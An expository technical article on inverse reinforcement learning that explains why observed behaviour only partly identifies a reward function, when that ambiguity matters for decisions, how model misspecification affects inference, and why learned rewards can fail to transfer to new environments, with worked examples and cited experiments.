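# When reward ambiguity matters for decisions, and how to act when the reward is only partly identified

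## Rewards, environments and what behaviour leaves undetermined

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it did. The answer is a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state, action or transition. The agent is assumed to act to make the sum of those numbers large. Ng and Russell (2000) introduced the problem to machine learning in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Economists had already worked for some years on dynamic discrete choice, the closely related problem of recovering people's preferences from sequences of decisions, such as which job offers they accept. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both literatures in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that they have converged on similar mathematics.

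Copied behaviour is of little use once circumstances change, but a planner can optimise a learned reward again under the new ones. In the largest application that Rawat and Rust know of, Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, capturing how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on this reward improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

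Behaviour usually fits many reward functions, and more data of the same kind does not narrow them to one. Econometricians call this partial identification. Anyone who acts on the inferred reward therefore does so without knowing which candidate is right. Whether that matters depends on the decision, since the same action may be best under every candidate.

### Environments, policies and returns

An environment is a decision problem without the reward. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, a starting state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Adding a reward function R makes it a Markov decision process ("Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action). A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random.

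The return of a run through the environment is the discounted sum of its rewards:

R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

where s₀ is the starting state, a₀ the action taken there, s₁ the state that follows, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts for 8.1. Chance enters through the transitions and perhaps through the policy, so one ranks policies by expected return. A policy with the highest expected return is optimal.

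It often helps to replace the policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often, with discounting, the policy visits each pair of state and action:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the sum over t of γᵗ × Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes these numbers add up to one. For example, if an agent starts at home, goes to work and stays there, then with γ = 0.9 its occupancy is 0.1 for home and 0.9 for work. If the reward is 0 per step at home and 2 at work, the expected return is (0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2) / (1 − 0.9) = 18, which matches the sum of the discounted rewards. In general, expected return is the occupancy-weighted sum of rewards divided by 1 − γ, so it is linear in the occupancy measure when the reward is fixed, and linear in the reward when the policy is fixed. The statement "this policy does at least as well as that one" is therefore a linear inequality on the unknown reward. Most of the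 later computations use this linearity.

A policy's regret under a given reward is the return of the best policy minus the policy's own return. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the policy is optimal.

### From behaviour back to reward

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires a model of behaviour, an assumed link between the reward and the observed choices. The oldest such model is exact optimality, which assumes that the demonstrator (the agent whose behaviour was recorded) has zero regret under its own reward. The feasible set is then the set of all rewards under which the demonstrator has zero regret. In the occupancy notation of *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), a reward r belongs to the feasible set if r·d_E ≥ r·d for every occupancy measure d that some policy can produce. Here d_E is the demonstrator's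 occupancy measure, and the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up the results.

There is also a recipe that generates the members of the set, at least when the demonstrator's action in every state is on record. Pick any number V(s) for each state. Pick a penalty A(s, a) of zero or more for each action the demonstrator does not take, and set the penalty to zero for the actions it does take. Then

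r(s, a) = V(s) − γ × (the average of V over next states) − A(s, a)

is feasible, and every feasible reward has this form for some choice of V and A. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the version for problems with a fixed number of steps. The recipe makes the extent of the ambiguity easy to see: there is one free number for every state and one free non-negative number for every action not taken.

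Other kinds of data leave a different set of possible rewards. Noisy-optimality models assume that the demonstrator sometimes takes worse actions, with a probability that falls exponentially with how much worse they are. Under this assumption, choice frequencies determine the sizes of value differences as well as their signs. Preference comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two trajectories (runs through the environment), constrain total reward over whole trajectories rather than the choices made in single states.

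Economists derive the same choice probabilities as the noisy models by assuming that people optimise exactly but respond to temporary shocks to their preferences, which the observer cannot see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that, for the standard distribution of shocks, no record of states and actions can distinguish the two accounts.

### How two rewards can be indistinguishable

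*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) catalogues the changes to a reward that leave each kind of data unchanged. Most of what follows involves four of these changes.

**Positive scaling.** Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant multiplies all returns by the same constant, so the ranking of policies does not change. Someone who values the fast route at 3 and the slow one at 1 therefore behaves exactly like someone who values them at 30 and 10. If their choices were noisy and the observer knew the noise level, the difference would be detectable, because the person with values of 30 and 10 would take the slow route less often.

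**Potential shaping.** Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which additions to a reward leave the optimal policy alone. Their answer begins with a potential, an arbitrary number Φ(s) attached to each state, and replaces the reward by

R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where s' is the next state. Suppose a commuter goes from home to the station and from there to the office, where the trip ends. The first leg pays 0, the second pays 10, and γ = 0.9, so the return is 9. Now give the station a potential of 5 and the other places 0. The first leg pays 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the second pays 10 − 5 = 5, for a return of 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. The shaping has paid part of the reward early and taken it back later. If the station also had a café worth 2, its reward would drop to −3, and the office would still beat it by 8.

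The general proof works the same way. Along any trajectory, the added terms are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on, and they cancel until only −Φ(s₀) remains. The return of every trajectory from the same start therefore shifts by the same amount, so no comparison between policies changes. If the process never ends, adding a constant to every reward is a special case in which every state has the same potential. If the process can end, the definition fixes the potential of terminal states at zero, and a constant bonus per step can change which policy is best because it rewards the agent for putting off finishing.

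A bonus that does not come from a potential can change which behaviour is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, gives an undiscounted example in which a bicycle loses 1 per move and earns 100 for reaching a goal. If the bicycle also gets a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal and nothing for moves away from it, one move forward and one back nets 2 − 1 = +1, so riding back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. If the bonus comes instead from a potential that rises by 3 at each position towards the goal, the move back loses an extra 3 and the round trip nets −2, as it did without the bonus. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), whom Klassen quotes, met this problem in practice when their simulated cyclist rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

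Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change to the reward other than potential shaping or positive scaling can make the resulting policy suboptimal in some environment. In a single known environment, many more changes are harmless, which is why the penalties in the recipe above can be chosen freely.

**Redistribution among next states.** Rewards may depend on the state an action leads to. Suppose a taxi to the airport arrives on time with probability 0.8 and late with probability 0.2. A reward of 10 for on time and 0 for late averages 8, and so does a reward of 5 for on time and 20 for late. A traveller with either reward values the taxi at 8 and makes the same choices, although the one with the second reward would rather be late. Only the average over next states enters the expected return, so choices between actions reveal only that average. Skalse and colleagues note that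 this ambiguity disappears if rewards are assumed to depend only on the state and action. That assumption is common, but it may be false for a traveller who cares whether the taxi arrives on time.

**States never visited.** The reward in states a demonstrator never visits can take almost any value, provided that entering them doesn't look better than what the demonstrator chose. Suppose a demonstrator is at a junction where staying gives a reward of 1 per step forever, worth 10 in total at γ = 0.9. The other action leads into a valley from which there is no return, and the demonstrator never takes it. If entering gives a reward of 0, the valley can be worth at most 10 / 0.9 ≈ 11.1 in total, or about 1.1 per step, and there is no lower limit. If entering gives a reward of −100, the valley could give up to 12.2 per step and still be consistent with the observed choice.

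*Reward Compatibility* (2025) points out that earlier definitions of the feasible set assumed the demonstrator's action was on record in every state, visited or not. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) considers the rewards that stay feasible whatever the demonstrator would have done in unvisited states, and finds that they must make all actions in those states equally good, which is not a sensible thing to learn. The newer definition constrains the reward only through the states the demonstrator reaches.

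If the demonstrator is noisily optimal, its behaviour determines the scale of the reward (given the noise level) and removes most of the freedom over unvisited states, because it eventually tries every action and so reaches every state it can. Skalse and colleagues prove that the remaining freedom consists of potential shaping, redistribution of reward among next states, and the rewards of transitions that no policy can reach. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends results of this type to continuous states and actions. Noisy comparisons between whole trajectories from the start leave less freedom, allowing only changes to the rewards of unreachable transitions and shaping that gives all starting states the same potential.

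### The all-zero reward and the missing scale

Under exact optimality, the feasible set always contains the reward that is zero everywhere, because that reward makes every policy optimal, including the observed one. Skalse and colleagues exclude it by assuming that the demonstrator takes every optimal action at least some of the time, so an action never taken must be worse. This is a strong assumption, since a person may choose the same one of several equally good actions out of habit. A noisy-optimality model also excludes the zero reward, unless the demonstrator chooses uniformly at random.

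Ng and Russell responded by adding criteria for choosing among the feasible rewards, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), the criteria are to maximise the gap between the demonstrator's action and the alternatives, cap the reward so that this gap cannot grow for ever, and penalise large rewards so that most states get none. These criteria select a single reward, but they are conventions, and the behaviour gives no reason to prefer that reward to the others in the feasible set.

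The cap is there because the feasible set is unbounded. If a reward r fits, so does 1,000r. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, observe that the set is also unbounded under noisy optimality, because shaping potentials can be arbitrarily large. They add that a rule which guards against the worst candidate needs some bound. One of the methods they review keeps every reward between −1 and 1. Kim and colleagues instead require rewards to be non-negative and to add up to one. This rules out the all-zero reward but still allows a reward that is the same small positive number everywhere, which also makes every policy optimal.

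### A courier, a road and a river

A small example illustrates most of these ideas. A courier can deliver a parcel by road, which has value x, or by river, which has value y. Both values lie between 0 and 1 to fix the scale. There is one decision and no later consequences, so discounting plays no part. The observer sees the courier take the road and assumes the choice is exactly optimal. The feasible set is then every pair (x, y) with x ≥ y, which forms a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). It includes the all-zero reward at (0, 0), and the courier is indifferent between the routes wherever x = y. Observing the same choice on a thousand more days would not change the feasible set.

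Then the road closes, and the courier can only take the river or wait. Waiting has a known value of 0.4 on the same scale. It was not an option before, so the observer cannot tell from the old choice how it compares with the road or the river. The pairs (0.9, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.1) both fit everything the observer has seen. If the first is true, the river is the better choice and waiting has a regret of 0.4. If the second is true, waiting is better and the river has a regret of 0.3.

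A richer model of behaviour would narrow the set but still leave y undetermined. If the courier had taken the road on 60% of days, then under a noisy-optimality model with a noise scale of 1, x − y would be ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and the triangle would shrink to a line segment. Along that segment, y still runs from 0 to about 0.59, a range that includes 0.4.

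## Checking whether the ambiguity affects the intended use

The observer of the courier does not know what the river is worth. While both routes are open, the observer can choose well without knowing this, because the road is at least as good as the river under every candidate reward. Once the road closes, the right action depends on the river's value. Skalse and colleagues give a test that distinguishes these two situations for any kind of data and any use of the learned reward.

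### The test

The test compares two functions, both of which take a reward as input. The function f returns the data that an agent with that reward would produce if the observer could watch for ever. For a noisily optimal agent, f(R) is the frequency of every action in every state. The function g returns whatever the user wants to compute from the reward, such as the optimal policies in a particular environment. The ambiguity is harmless exactly when, for every pair of rewards R₁ and R₂,

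f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

To see why, let R* be the agent's true reward. With unlimited data, a learning method returns some reward R' that fits the data, so f(R') = f(R*), but the data don't affect which of the fitting rewards it returns. The user then computes g(R'). If the condition holds, g(R') = g(R*) whichever fitting reward the method returned. If it fails, two rewards exist that produce the same data but different results, and no amount of further data of that kind would reveal a wrong choice.

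A single such pair shows that a source fails. Showing that it passes requires listing all the changes to a reward that preserve f's output and checking that each also preserves g's output.

The function f partitions all possible rewards into groups, where the rewards in each group produce identical data. The use g has its own partition, which groups rewards that give the same result. This second partition is the ambiguity tolerance of the use. The condition holds when every f-group lies inside a single g-group, which means that f's partition refines g's.

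Refinement also orders data sources, since a source with a finer partition is at least as informative as one with a coarser partition. Anything one can compute from f is at least as ambiguous as f. For example, one can compute a noisily optimal policy from the action values, so a record of the policy leaves open everything that those values leave open. The order is partial because two sources may each resolve an ambiguity that the other does not.

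### The courier, with the road open and closed

The courier's possible rewards are the points (x, y) of a square, where x is the value of the road and y is the value of the river. An optimal courier's choice of route splits the square along the diagonal x = y. If the user only has to choose between the same two routes, g splits the square along the same diagonal and the ambiguity is harmless. If the road is closed, g splits the square along the horizontal line y = 0.4, above which the river is better than waiting. That line cuts through the triangle of rewards that fit the data, so the test fails. For example, (0.9, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.1) both fit the data, but the river is better under the first and waiting is better under the second.

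The points on the diagonal need some care because an indifferent courier might take the road every day. The all-zero reward would then fit the data, and a planner that learned it could send the next parcel by river. The assumption that the demonstrator sometimes takes each of its best actions excludes this case. Skalse and colleagues add that little goes wrong in policy optimisation if this assumption is false. An observer who wrongly concludes that the river is worse will send the parcel by road, which is still one of the best routes.

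The test covers every dataset a source could produce, but someone who already has the data only needs to examine one group. Suppose the courier's choices are noisy, with a noise scale of 1. If the courier took the road on 60% of days, y could be above or below 0.4, so the observer cannot choose between the river and waiting. If it was 70% of days, x − y is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Since x is at most 1, y is then at most 0.15, and waiting is better under every candidate. Noisy route choices fail the test in general, but the 70% record would be enough to choose waiting if the noise scale and the upper limit on x are right.

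### What each kind of data is enough for

Two common models of noisy behaviour leave exactly the same ambiguity about the reward, although they predict different behaviour. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's value), where β measures how reliable the agent is and the value assumes that it will act optimally from then on. A maximum-causal-entropy agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness at every step, so it favours actions that leave several good options open. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates the second model with a choice between a direct train and a slightly faster route with several changes. A perfect planner would take the faster route, but a traveller who might miss a connection may well take the direct train.

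The table lists the main results for unlimited data and a reward used in the environment where it was learned. A fragment is a piece of a trajectory, possibly with only one step or none.

| Data source | What it leaves open | Enough for an optimal policy? | Enough to rank all policies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy, showing all the best actions | Any change that keeps the same actions best | Yes | Rarely |
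| Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy policy | Potential shaping; redistribution among next states | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states; unreachable transitions | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Impossible transitions | Yes | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least the same as noisy ones, plus positive scaling | Not in general | Not in general |
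| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Impossible transitions and positive scaling; in some environments much more | Not in general | Not in general |

The entries for ranking follow from Skalse and Abate's theorem that two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by potential shaping, redistribution among next states and positive scaling. A source that leaves only those changes open, or changes to transitions the agent can never make, therefore determines the full ranking, including the best policy.

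An optimal policy provides little information about the reward, and for the same reason it can often be computed from a reward that is only partly known. The noisy policies and noisy comparisons provide more information than this computation needs, but noiseless comparisons can provide too little. Even a source that provides enough may no longer do so if the environment changes, because the environment is part of the definition of g. Skalse and colleagues prove that a change in the transition probabilities can remove the guarantee for most of these sources.

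### Why perfect comparisons can reveal less than noisy ones

A taxi arrives on time with probability 0.8, which is worth 10 to the traveller, and very late with probability 0.2, which is worth 0. A train always arrives slightly late. A person who compares single trips without error will rank the punctual taxi first, the train second and the late taxi last. This order fits both a traveller who values the train at 9 and one who values it at 5. The taxi is worth 8 on average, so the first traveller should take the train and the second should take the taxi. Ordinal comparisons like these give the order of the outcomes but not the distances between their values, and choices involving gambles depend on those distances.

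If every action had only one possible outcome, the order of the trajectories would be enough to choose a plan, because each plan would lead to one trajectory and the best plan would be the one whose trajectory ranked highest.

Errors supply the missing distances if they become rarer as the stakes grow. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, a person who values the train at 9 prefers the punctual taxi in 73% of comparisons, and one who values it at 5 does so in more than 99%. The observer can work backwards from these frequencies. If p is the share of comparisons in which the person prefers a single step to an empty fragment, which has a return of 0, then the reward of that step is

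R = (1/β) × ln(p / (1 − p)).

This is why noisy comparisons of fragments determine the reward of every possible transition, including its scale when β is known.

The advantage comes entirely from the assumed form of the noise. If someone presses the wrong button in 5% of comparisons regardless of the options, their errors carry no information about distances. Skalse and colleagues make the same point about many other kinds of decision noise, and add that inferring distances from errors requires repeating each comparison enough times to measure exactly how often the person chooses each option.

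The amount of ambiguity that noiseless comparisons leave depends on the environment. Suppose an environment has one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. One step of the better action is as good as two steps of the other, and this tie fixes the ratio between the rewards, so only their scale is unknown. In an environment where a single step gives a positive reward and all later steps give zero, any positive value for that reward fits the comparisons. Their paper leaves the exact ambiguity of noiseless comparisons between whole trajectories as an open problem.

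A more dependable remedy is to have people compare gambles directly, for instance a train with a certain arrival time against a taxi with a 20% chance of being very late. These preferences determine the reward up to positive scaling, changes to unreachable transitions, and shaping with equal potential at the starting states. This result requires no assumption about noise, but it holds only if the person ranks gambles by expected return.

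### Combining sources

Two data sources are incomparable when each separates some pair of rewards that the other cannot. Using both then leaves strictly less ambiguity than using either alone, because the combined data separate every pair that at least one of the sources separates.

One such pair of sources is action values (the expected return from taking an action and then acting optimally) and the returns of whole trips. Action values cannot distinguish the taxi traveller with rewards of 10 and 0 from the one with rewards of 5 and 20, but trip returns can, because a punctual trip has a return of 10 for the first and 5 for the second. The commuter's original and shaped rewards both give the trip from home a return of 9, so trip returns cannot distinguish them. Action values can, because going on from the station is worth 10 under the original reward and 5 under the shaped one.

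Together, the two sources determine the reward of every transition the agent can reach. Shaping by Φ leaves both sources unchanged only if Φ(s) equals γ times the average of Φ at the next state, for every reachable state and action. Because γ is below 1, only Φ = 0 satisfies this.

In practice the gain may be small. Skalse and colleagues observe that most data sources within one environment seem to have similar kinds of ambiguity, and they see more promise in data from several environments. Reducing the ambiguity can also leave the part of the reward that matters uncertain. If the observer learned that the courier also prefers the road to a bicycle worth 0.5, this would rule out part of the triangle, but the river could still be worth anything from 0 to 1.

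### What a pass or a fail leaves out

Even if the ambiguity doesn't affect which policies are optimal, it may affect how imperfect ones are ranked. Suppose two people both value the road at 1, but one values the river at 0.9 and waiting at 0, while the other has these two values reversed. They agree on the best action but rank the other two in opposite orders. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis with the same title as the 2024 paper, proves that rewards can disagree in this way in every environment with finitely many states and actions, except one with a single state and two actions. The proof is a counting argument. There are only finitely many ways to specify which actions are best in each state, but infinitely many rankings of policies, so some rewards must share their best actions and rank policies differently.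 The courier with both routes open is an example of the exception, because a policy there is better the more often it takes the road.

Reinforcement learning algorithms often fail to find the optimal policy, so a reward with the correct optimal policy may still lead them to the wrong second-best one.

Failing the check doesn't show how much a wrong choice could lose. The closed-road problem would also fail if the only candidate values for the river were 0.39 and 0.41, but a wrong choice would then lose only 0.01. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) develops some tools for measuring this loss.

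The test also assumes unlimited data. In the noisy version of the courier problem, waiting is certain to be better only if the courier takes the road more than about 65% of the time in the long run. If the courier took the road on 70 of 100 days, the standard error would be between 4 and 5 percentage points, so the observer could not yet be confident that the long-run frequency is above that threshold.

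### When the model of behaviour is wrong

People are neither optimal nor exactly Boltzmann-rational, but if a method assumes they are one or the other, its output won't show that the assumption is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that such a method still returns a well-defined reward, which may not be the agent's own.

Skalse and Abate extend the test to this case. Let f map each reward to the behaviour the observer's model predicts, and let h map it to the agent's actual behaviour. The method then infers a reward R₁ for which f(R₁) = h(R₂), where R₂ is the true reward. The error in the model is harmless if this equality always implies that R₁ and R₂ are equivalent for the intended use. They prove that, when f passes the original test, the harmless errors are those where the real agent behaves as the modelled agent would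 after a change to its reward that doesn't affect that use. For example, doubling all rewards has the same effect on a Boltzmann-rational agent as doubling β, and it doesn't change the ranking of policies. An observer who is wrong about β will therefore still recover the right ranking.

How much error is tolerable depends on the use. If the user only needs optimal policies, the Boltzmann model works for any agent that takes every action at least occasionally and its best actions most often. This condition is broad but excludes some maximum-causal-entropy agents, such as the traveller who usually takes the direct train for fear of missing a connection. A Boltzmann observer would wrongly conclude that the direct train is the better route. If the user needs the full ranking, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong β, and the maximum-causal-entropy model tolerates only a wrong weight on its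 randomness bonus.

The optimality model tolerates no errors by this standard. But the standard is strict, because it requires the learned and true rewards to have the same set of optimal policies. The indifferent courier who always takes the road fails it, even though acting on the learned reward does no harm in that case.

Errors about the discount factor or the transition probabilities are more serious, because none of the three models tolerates them, however small. Suppose the observer of the commuter's trip assumes γ = 0.9 and learns a reward that includes a potential of 1,000 at the station. At γ = 0.9 the potential doesn't change the trip's return, because the first leg gains 900 and the second loses 1,000, which is worth 900 after discounting. If the true discount factor is 0.91, the gain is still 900 but the loss is worth 910. The trip's return falls from 9.1 to −0.9, and staying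 at home for 0 looks better. Researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and there is extensive evidence that people do not discount at a constant rate.

The agent, as well as the observer, can be wrong about the transition probabilities, and people plan according to the world as they think it is. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) therefore treats both the agent's reward and its whole model of the world as partly identified, and derives which actions the agent might take given that uncertainty.

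*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines whether small errors in the model lead to only small errors in the inferred reward. It measures the error in the reward with a distance that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite order. If the discount factor or the transition probabilities are slightly wrong, the error cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5. Small errors in the observed policy can cause even larger errors in the reward. With a noise scale of 1, a courier who values the road 0.01 above the river takes the road on 50.25% of days, and one with the opposite preference takes it on 49.75%, so an error of half a percentage point in the observed frequency can reverse the inferred preference.

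These are worst cases, and some of them are easy to avoid. The last one arises only for an agent that hardly cares which action it takes, and the commuter's problem arises only if the learning method settles on very large potentials. Skalse and Abate find that most of their analysis still holds when they restrict which rewards are plausible. But they also cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), who found that wrong behaviour models can cause large errors in the inferred reward and that the errors shrink as the model improves. This gives some reason to think better models of human behaviour are worth having, even if no proof can guarantee that a nearly correct model is good enough.

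## Why a reward learned in one environment can fail in another

People often learn a reward from demonstrations in one environment so that they can use it in another, for example to train a robot in simulation and then run it in a real kitchen. Two rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well may lead to different actions in the new environment, and the planner cannot tell from the old data which one to trust.

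### When the odds change

Suppose action a leads to state X or state Y with probability 0.5 each, and action b is worth 0.3 in every environment. The reward is 1 for X and 0 for Y, so a is worth 0.5 and an optimal agent chooses it. Someone watching the agent could instead infer a reward of −9 for X and 10 for Y, which also averages 0.5. Even if the agent's choices are noisy, the observer can learn only the average from them.

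Now the probabilities change to 0.9 for X and 0.1 for Y. Action a is worth 0.9 under the true reward, but 0.9 × (−9) + 0.1 × 10 = −7.1 under the inferred reward, so the planner picks b and loses 0.6.

The inferred reward could have given a look any other value in the new environment. Let u and v be the inferred rewards for X and Y. They must satisfy 0.5u + 0.5v = 0.5 to fit the old behaviour in the same way as the true reward, and 0.9u + 0.1v = L to make a look worth L in the new environment. For every L, both equations hold when u = (L − 0.1)/0.8 and v = 1 − u.

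Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. For any true reward and any old and new transition probabilities, we can choose an arbitrary number for each state-action pair whose probabilities differ. Some reward then has the same expected value as the true one for every state-action pair in the old environment, while its expected values in the new environment equal the chosen numbers wherever the probabilities differ. The proof solves two equations like those above for each state-action pair. A solution always exists because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

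The result applies to any data that can be computed from action values, including optimal and noisily optimal behaviour. It does not apply to noisy comparisons between whole trajectories, because these show how much better one outcome is than another. But even these comparisons give no information about transitions that the agent could not reach before and now can.

This is an existence result, so a learning method need not return rewards as extreme as −9 and 10. Which reward it returns depends on its inductive bias, meaning its built-in preference among rewards that fit. If the environment changes only slightly, a large error requires extreme rewards. For example, if the probability of X rose only to 0.51, rewards of about −380 and 380 would be needed to make action a seem worth −7.1. With that same small change, a learner that kept all rewards between 0 and 1 would misestimate action a's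 value by at most 0.02. But keeping rewards in that range does not prevent a bad choice when the probability rises to 0.9. Rewards of 0 for X and 1 for Y fit the old behaviour and make action a seem worth 0.1, so the planner again picks b and loses 0.6.

### Rewards that depend only on the state and action

The theorem requires rewards that depend on the next state. If action a gave the same reward whether it led to X or Y, changing the probabilities of X and Y would not change its expected reward.

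Choice frequencies cannot rule out potential shaping, which can cause the same failure. Suppose the agent collects the reward one step later, earning 1 for any action in X and 0 for any action in Y, so the reward depends only on the current state and action. Now suppose X has a potential of 10 and Y has a potential of −10, with no discounting. Shaping lowers the reward in X to −9 and raises the reward in Y to 10. It also adds the next state's average potential to the reward for a, and at the old odds this average is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0. At the new odds, it should be 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. The learned reward still contains the old 0, so the computed value of a is −7.1 instead of 0.9.

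In general, the learned reward misjudges an action in the new environment by

γ × (the average of Φ over next states at the old odds − the average of Φ at the new odds).

This problem is weaker than the one in the theorem because each state has only one free number, shared by all actions leading to that state, so the learner can no longer misjudge every action independently. If the data reveal only which actions are optimal, more rewards are consistent with them, since the penalties for actions not taken may also fit only the old environment.

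### When shaping survives

Shaping does no harm in a new environment if the learned reward keeps the next state as an input. The added term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) then depends on the state the agent reaches. These terms cancel along every trajectory, whatever its probability, so the ranking of policies survives any change in the transition probabilities. The ranking can change if a learner stores the reward as a function of state and action only, because it must then replace Φ(s') with its average under the old transition probabilities.

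The earlier commuter example shows the difference. At γ = 0.9, a potential of 5 at the station changed the rewards for the two legs of the trip from 0 and 10 to 4.5 and 5. Suppose the commuter can reach the station by bus or on foot, and the bus route then changes so that it loops back to the commuter's home. If the reward depends on the next state, the reward for a trip from home to home is 0, and the planner chooses to walk. If the reward depends only on the state and action, boarding the bus still earns 4.5. The planner then chooses to ride in circles forever, which is worth 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45, compared with 9 for walking to the station and going to work.

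A change in the discount factor causes errors even if the reward still takes the next state as an input. The shaping terms no longer cancel, as in the earlier case of an observer who assumed the wrong discount factor. If the learner shaped the reward with γ and the planner uses γ', each later visit to a state s leaves a discounted remainder of (γ − γ') × Φ(s).

### Transfer experiments

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward entangled when it depends in this way on the dynamics of the training environment. They studied adversarial methods, which train a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's and train the learner to fool the classifier. In a simple version, the classifier's score for each action converges to the action's advantage, which is the value of the action minus the value of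 the state. The advantage is the true reward after shaping, with each state's value as the potential, averaged over next states using the training environment's transition probabilities. It is a good signal for imitation, but in a new environment it still rewards the agent for doing what the expert would have done in the old one.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) splits the classifier's score into g(s) + γh(s') − h(s). The h terms can absorb the shaping, and the planner then uses only g, which depends on the current state alone. g equals the true reward up to a constant if transitions are deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and a further condition on how states connect is met.

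Fu and colleagues first tested this in small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions. The version with state-only rewards recovered the true reward, which still produced optimal behaviour after they replaced the transition probabilities. The version with state-action rewards learned the advantage function instead, and under the new probabilities it did only slightly better than random actions.

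In a second test, the agent had to reach a goal in a maze. A wall forced it to go round the left side during training and the right side afterwards. Only the version with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. State-action rewards favoured the old path, which the wall now blocked. The two versions of AIRL differed only in the form of the reward, so this comparison is good evidence that entanglement caused the failure.

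The third test changed the agent's body. Fu and colleagues learned a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant" running forwards, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. Planning with the state-only reward scored 130, as the ant learned to turn and crawl on its hind legs. A policy imitated from the intact ant scored −59. Planning with the true reward scored 316, so the learned reward was useful but fell well short of the true one. An older adversarial method scored about −44, but it had also done poorly with the intact ant, so its failure is weak evidence about transfer.

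Restricting rewards to states can also lower performance. On a simulated running-cheetah benchmark where the environment stayed the same, AIRL scored 1,840 with state-action rewards and 892 with state-only ones. The benchmark's reward includes a penalty for effort, which may not be expressible as a function of the state alone.

More recent work changes the goal as well as the dynamics. Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) trained their method, ConTraIRL, on demonstrations that covered some combinations of dynamics (such as friction) and goals (such as a target speed), then tested it on new combinations of the same dynamics and goals. ConTraIRL learns two summaries of each state, one meant to capture only the dynamics and the other only the goal. The reward measures how well the learner's states match the expert's on both summaries at the same stage of the task. Across four simulated robots, ConTraIRL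 achieved 93 to 97% of the expert's return. TraIRL, an earlier method with a single summary, achieved 50 to 57%, although it reached at least 96% when only the dynamics varied. In simulated care tasks such as feeding a person, with new combinations of task and obstacles, ConTraIRL succeeded 62% of the time and the best alternative 31%.

These results relied on some expert data from the target environment, usually 20% of the states in one trajectory. With 10%, ConTraIRL's score for the cheetah fell from 95% to 53%. With none, it scored 4%, and the three other methods scored between 3% and 6%. The training demonstrations had included every goal and every kind of dynamics, so these low scores are discouraging for anyone hoping to transfer a reward without target data. Ambiguity was not necessarily the cause, because neural networks may also extrapolate badly to unfamiliar states.

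### Distinguishing ambiguity from other causes

A transferred reward can also fail because there were too few demonstrations or because the demonstrator did not behave as the model assumed. More demonstrations of the same kind reduce only the sampling error that comes from having too few.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound that separates these causes. They assume that the demonstrator maximises a state-action reward plus a bonus for randomness, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss in a new environment is at most about

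1 / (number of demonstrations) + (dependence of the new environment on parts of the reward that no training environment reveals).

The first term goes to zero as demonstrations accumulate, but the second remains because it comes from shaping and from states the demonstrator could not reach. If the demonstrator departs from the assumed model, this adds a further error proportional to how far its behaviour falls short of optimal.

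Villin and colleagues also measured these losses in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave each method 100 expert trajectories and recorded its worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments. When the training environments differed strongly from one another, a reward learned in one of them had a worst loss of 0.18. Dividing the same number of trajectories evenly among ten environments reduced this to 0.03. Copying the demonstrator's actions from one environment gave 0.15, so the reward learned in a single environment transferred slightly worse than imitation.

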